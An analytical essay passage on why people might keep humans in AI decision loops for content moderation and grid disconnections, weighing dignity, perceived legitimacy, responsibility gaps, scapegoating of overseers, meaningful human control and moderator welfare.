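Defending human judgement on accuracy alone is risky. *Brennan-Marquez & Henderson on AI Decisionmakers* (2018) reproduces a summary in which the two legal scholars accept that people can catch errors that machines miss, but predict that this argument "will wear thin as technology evolves". They look for a reason to keep people involved that would still hold even if machines made fewer mistakes.

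### A judgement that only a person can give

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on "role-reversibility", the idea that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A judge who sentences a thief could one day stand trial. Software can't go to prison or lose its livelihood, so it can never be in the position of the person it judges. If role-reversibility is essential to a legitimate judgement, software can't make one, however accurate it is.

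Some people reach a similar conclusion by appealing to dignity. They argue that an important decision about someone should treat her as a person, and that software treats her only as a collection of data. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of reviews by law professors, raises this concern about robot judges, asking whether one would offend human dignity even if its data were accurate and unbiased.

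The best objection to this argument is based on how moderation works in practice. In their Verfassungsblog article, Griffin and Stallman doubt that it serves anyone's dignity to have a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at a post. A reviewer with a few seconds and a script can't listen to the post's author or consider what makes her case unusual. The platform could truthfully tell her that a person had judged her, but she would have received almost nothing of what she is owed under the argument.

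One can reply that this objection applies only to hurried review. It supports proper review of fewer cases, such as account bans, for which Griffin and Stallman recommend it.

The reply leaves open whether it matters in itself that the reviewer is human. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong view, that a human decision is inherently more respectful, from a weaker one, that people matter because they can take account of context, hear objections or give reasons. If an AI system could do all of this better than the available reviewers, someone who holds the weaker view should accept it, but someone who holds the strong view would still want a person to decide.

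Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, takes a position between these views. He thinks people want human involvement because they want decisions that those affected can discuss and justify to one another. A chatbot can now discuss a ban with a user at length, but that wouldn't satisfy Clyde if the user couldn't influence the rules. He wants the public, rather than companies or individual reviewers, to decide what counts as right.

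Dignity is little reason to have a person decide whether to isolate a substation, because the decision isn't a judgement of anyone. It matters more when a utility has to choose which district loses power. Software can carry out the disconnection, but residents can reasonably ask someone to justify the order in which districts are cut off. The engineers and officials who set that order beforehand are the ones who can justify it, so dignity is more a reason for public scrutiny of the plan than for an operator's approval at the time.

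### Whom the public accepts

Experiments can test what people regard as legitimate, though a process may seem legitimate without being so. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which a legal decision seemed less legitimate to participants the more AI was involved. But whether the data was gathered for that particular decision or compiled by a third party mattered far more to them than who decided.

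The closest test for moderation is *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, by Pan and colleagues (2022). They showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who was said to have made them: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than either algorithms or juries. Since juries are also people, this looks more like a preference for expertise than for human judgement.

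Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who made it. A platform that replaced its software with an expert panel would therefore still face complaints from people who disliked the panel's decisions.

*When AI Moderates Online Content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) describes another experiment, in which 676 people saw decisions about possible hate speech and suicidal posts. On average, participants trusted AI as much as human moderators. They trusted the system more if they could give it feedback, which suggests that a platform might gain more trust by giving users some influence than by telling them that a person is involved.

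These participants judged other people's posts and had nothing at stake. Someone whose business account has just disappeared may care much more about reaching a person. The experiments also didn't cover power or water, and their results don't transfer easily to those services. Facebook users see individual decisions and often have opinions about them, while most electricity customers never learn whether a relay or an operator cut off their supply.

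### Someone to answer for the harm

The responsibility argument is that when a decision causes serious harm, someone should answer for it. Software can't, because it can't feel guilt, pay compensation with its own money or owe anyone an explanation. A person can fairly take the blame only for what she could foresee and control. So people should keep enough knowledge and control for at least one of them to be answerable.

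Andreas Matthias described what happens without such control in *The responsibility gap* (2004). If a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, so they can't fairly be blamed for it. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Others, including Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), reject this conclusion.

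Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility", which has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four of them:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame, because nobody could have predicted or prevented the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their own decisions to one another, as when a reviewer has no idea why the software flagged a post.
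- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for example because a private company supplied its software.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design or use a system aren't aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm in the first place.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A law could make a utility compensate customers for any wrongful disconnection, whoever was at fault. The customers would get money but might never get an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations caused such gaps long before machine learning, because so many people contribute to each decision that no single person seems to be at fault. AI adds systems whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

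### Blame without control

An organisation can appear to close the accountability gap by putting a person next to the software and blaming her when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed, bought or neglected it.

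One of Elish's examples is the accident at Three Mile Island. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it mainly on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators made serious mistakes, but the control room's design gave them misleading information. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the filters that clogged that night and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers testing valves had followed instructions that cut corners to save time and money.

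Ten sailors died in a 2017 collision involving the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, after the crew lost track of which station was steering the ship. The screen showed which one was, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers. Blaming the captain made the case for redesigning the system look weaker than it was.

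The strongest objection to the responsibility argument is that requiring someone to answer for harm gives organisations a reason to appoint someone to blame, and the easiest choice is a junior employee with no real control. A Meta reviewer who approves whatever the software suggests, or a night operator who has two seconds to veto a shutdown, is likely to take the blame for the system's mistakes.

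### Meaningful human control

A reply to this objection has to explain what kind of control makes blame fair. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer two conditions, which they developed for the debate over autonomous weapons but intended to apply more widely.

The first, tracking, requires a system to respond reliably to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, including in circumstances unlike those where it has already worked. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A moderation model fails in the same way if it removes hate speech by reacting to slurs, because it will also remove a post that quotes a slur to condemn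 it.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. She must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. She doesn't have to be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink before driving.

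By this account, having a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the two conditions. A protective relay can meet both if its settings reflect good reasons for disconnecting a line and the engineer who chose those settings understood the consequences. A reviewer who presses "approve" without knowing what the software can and can't recognise doesn't help meet either condition.

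The tracing condition needs to be stronger to prevent scapegoating. A junior engineer might understand that a containment program could isolate every substation at once, warn her manager and be overruled. She understands the system, but blaming her would be unfair. The person who answers for the system should also have had effective authority over it, in this case the manager.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that tracking has a different difficulty. People can agree that a system must follow the relevant moral reasons but disagree about whose reasons those are. Software that removes every post a government orders it to remove follows the officials' reasons closely, but it may ignore the reasons of the people who wrote the posts. A system can also be under meaningful human control and pursue a bad goal, so meeting both conditions doesn't show that the right people are in charge.

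### Does help from an AI make people feel less responsible?

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how limiting an overseer's choices affects her sense of responsibility. In their experiment, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that encountered ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. A correct action remained available in the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure.

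Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Having two actions instead of six made no significant difference to these feelings. Only those with a single action made better decisions than the rest.

The people with only one available action were in much the same position as a reviewer who can only approve or reject a proposed removal. The AI improved their decisions by effectively choosing for them, and they seem to have noticed. This is a dilemma for a company that wants overseers to feel responsible, because the restriction reduced both mistakes and people's sense of responsibility.

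The result for two actions is more worrying, because a designer could remove most of an overseer's options and leave her feeling just as responsible as before. For this reason, Faas and colleagues warn against offering people a pretend choice. An overseer who feels fully responsible for a decision that software largely made is easy to blame, and may blame herself.

The participants had little or no experience of such work, and no real drone crashed. The study also measured how responsible they felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. The findings on other parties are less clear. The abstract reports no change in how responsible participants considered the AI, but the detailed results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Participants held the AI about as responsible as its developer. This concerned the researchers because an overseer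 who thinks of software as a moral agent may assume it has already considered the ethics of its recommendation.

### Who gains from each arrangement

Companies usually decide how to divide the work between people and software. The fourth argument is that they shouldn't make this choice alone, because they gain from cheap decisions and from having someone else to blame, while users, customers and workers bear much of the harm when decisions go wrong.

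Clyde thinks platform companies will reduce human review whenever they can because it costs money, and will keep just enough to satisfy the law. The remaining reviewers take responsibility for decisions but have no power over the rules, the software or which posts they see. He would hold executives and engineers accountable instead.

Governments may want leverage over whoever decides. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person may be in the loop partly so that powerful people can influence her. An official can threaten a local employee with arrest, but can't pressure a classifier that way. Automation can also increase a government's power, though. India's portal for blocking orders, for instance, lets officials remove posts without persuading anyone at Meta.

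In infrastructure, people mainly fear liability. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly hold a person in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, rather than the people who designed or bought the system. A utility might therefore want an operator to approve each disconnection, while the operator might prefer to let software decide so that she isn't blamed for a blackout. Both might say their preference is about safety.

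Users mostly want a way to get a wrong decision changed. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person subject to the decision. A platform could give its reviewers excellent tools and training and still leave a banned user with nobody to contact.

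A claim can be true even when the people making it stand to gain from it. Meta could save billions of dollars by replacing reviewers and also be right that its models make fewer mistakes. Its critics have something to gain too. Reviewers want to keep their jobs, and people who have lost accounts want them back whether or not they broke the rules.

This is correct, but the argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. If a company profits from a claim that only it can check, outsiders have good reason to ask for the evidence. Even an honest company with accurate software has to decide how many wrongful removals to accept to catch one more threat. Running a platform gives it no special insight into that question, and most of the resulting harm falls on other people.

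### The people who do the reviewing

Moderators also have an interest in who decides, because the work can harm them. Stenzel and colleagues describe how large platforms outsource much of this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where people in insecure jobs review very disturbing material. Griffin and Stallman add that moderators are poorly paid, have to work fast and are intensely monitored by managers.

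Some of the evidence that moderating content can harm people's mental health comes from lawsuits. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the work had damaged theirs. In 2024 lawyers for moderators in Kenya submitted diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder for more than 140 of them. People who sue are more likely than their colleagues to have suffered harm, so these cases don't show how common such harm is.

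A survey by Spence and colleagues, *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), is better evidence about what causes moderators' distress. Moderators who saw distressing material more often reported more psychological distress, and the link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it can't prove that the material caused the distress, but the pattern is what we would expect if it did.

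The harm that disturbing posts do to reviewers seems to favour automation, since software can remove a known video of a murder without anyone having to watch it again. But automation can also concentrate the harm on fewer people. Suppose 1,000 reviewers each check 400 posts a day, and 2% of the posts are disturbing. Each reviewer sees eight disturbing posts a day, and together they see 8,000. Software then takes over most of the easy cases, leaving 100 reviewers who still check 400 posts a day each, but 10% of those posts are disturbing. The total falls to 4,000, but each remaining reviewer now sees 40 a day.

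The platform therefore needs to improve working conditions as well as automate. It could limit how much disturbing material each person sees, blur images by default and spend part of the savings on counselling and longer breaks. Griffin and Stallman's smaller, better-paid workforce would fit this approach. These changes wouldn't help the 900 people who lost their jobs, some of whom may have had few other options. Griffin and Stallman consider protecting jobs a very bad reason to require human review of posts, given what the jobs are like. This is a persuasive argument about how to moderate, but a company that has profited from harmful work still owes something to the people who did it.

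### Which disagreements facts could settle

Asking each side what evidence would change its mind can show what a dispute is about. Suppose a campaigner opposes automatic bans because software doesn't understand context. If she withdrew her objection after a fair test showed that the software judged context better than reviewers, the dispute was about a fact. If she still objected, she may have believed all along that a ban requires a human judgement, or that the platform has too much power over its users.

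Several of the disagreements in this section are mostly factual. Researchers can test whether a model or a reviewer makes fewer mistakes under an agreed rule, whether overseers given a particular set of choices catch errors, and whether limits on exposure protect moderators' health. These studies would be hard to do well, partly because companies hold most of the data, but people with very different values could accept the results.

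Facts can inform a disagreement about values without ending it. A survey can show that most users would accept 20 wrongful removals to prevent one credible threat, but a member of a minority whose posts make up most of the 20 can reasonably reject that trade-off. No experiment can refute the strong view of dignity either, because that view makes no measurable predictions.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts and values. A platform, its users and a government might all accept that an independent person should hear appeals against bans, but disagree about who appoints her, who pays her and whether the platform must follow her decisions. They would all have reason to care, because someone who depends on the platform for funding may hesitate to rule against it.

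Disagreements about the substation should be easier to resolve, because the utility can test how quickly intruders spread and what isolation would interrupt. The operator's employer could reduce her fear of blame by agreeing in advance who is responsible for which decisions. The hardest question would probably be which customers should lose power first. Engineers can work out how long each district could cope without electricity, but residents may still disagree about whose hardship matters most.
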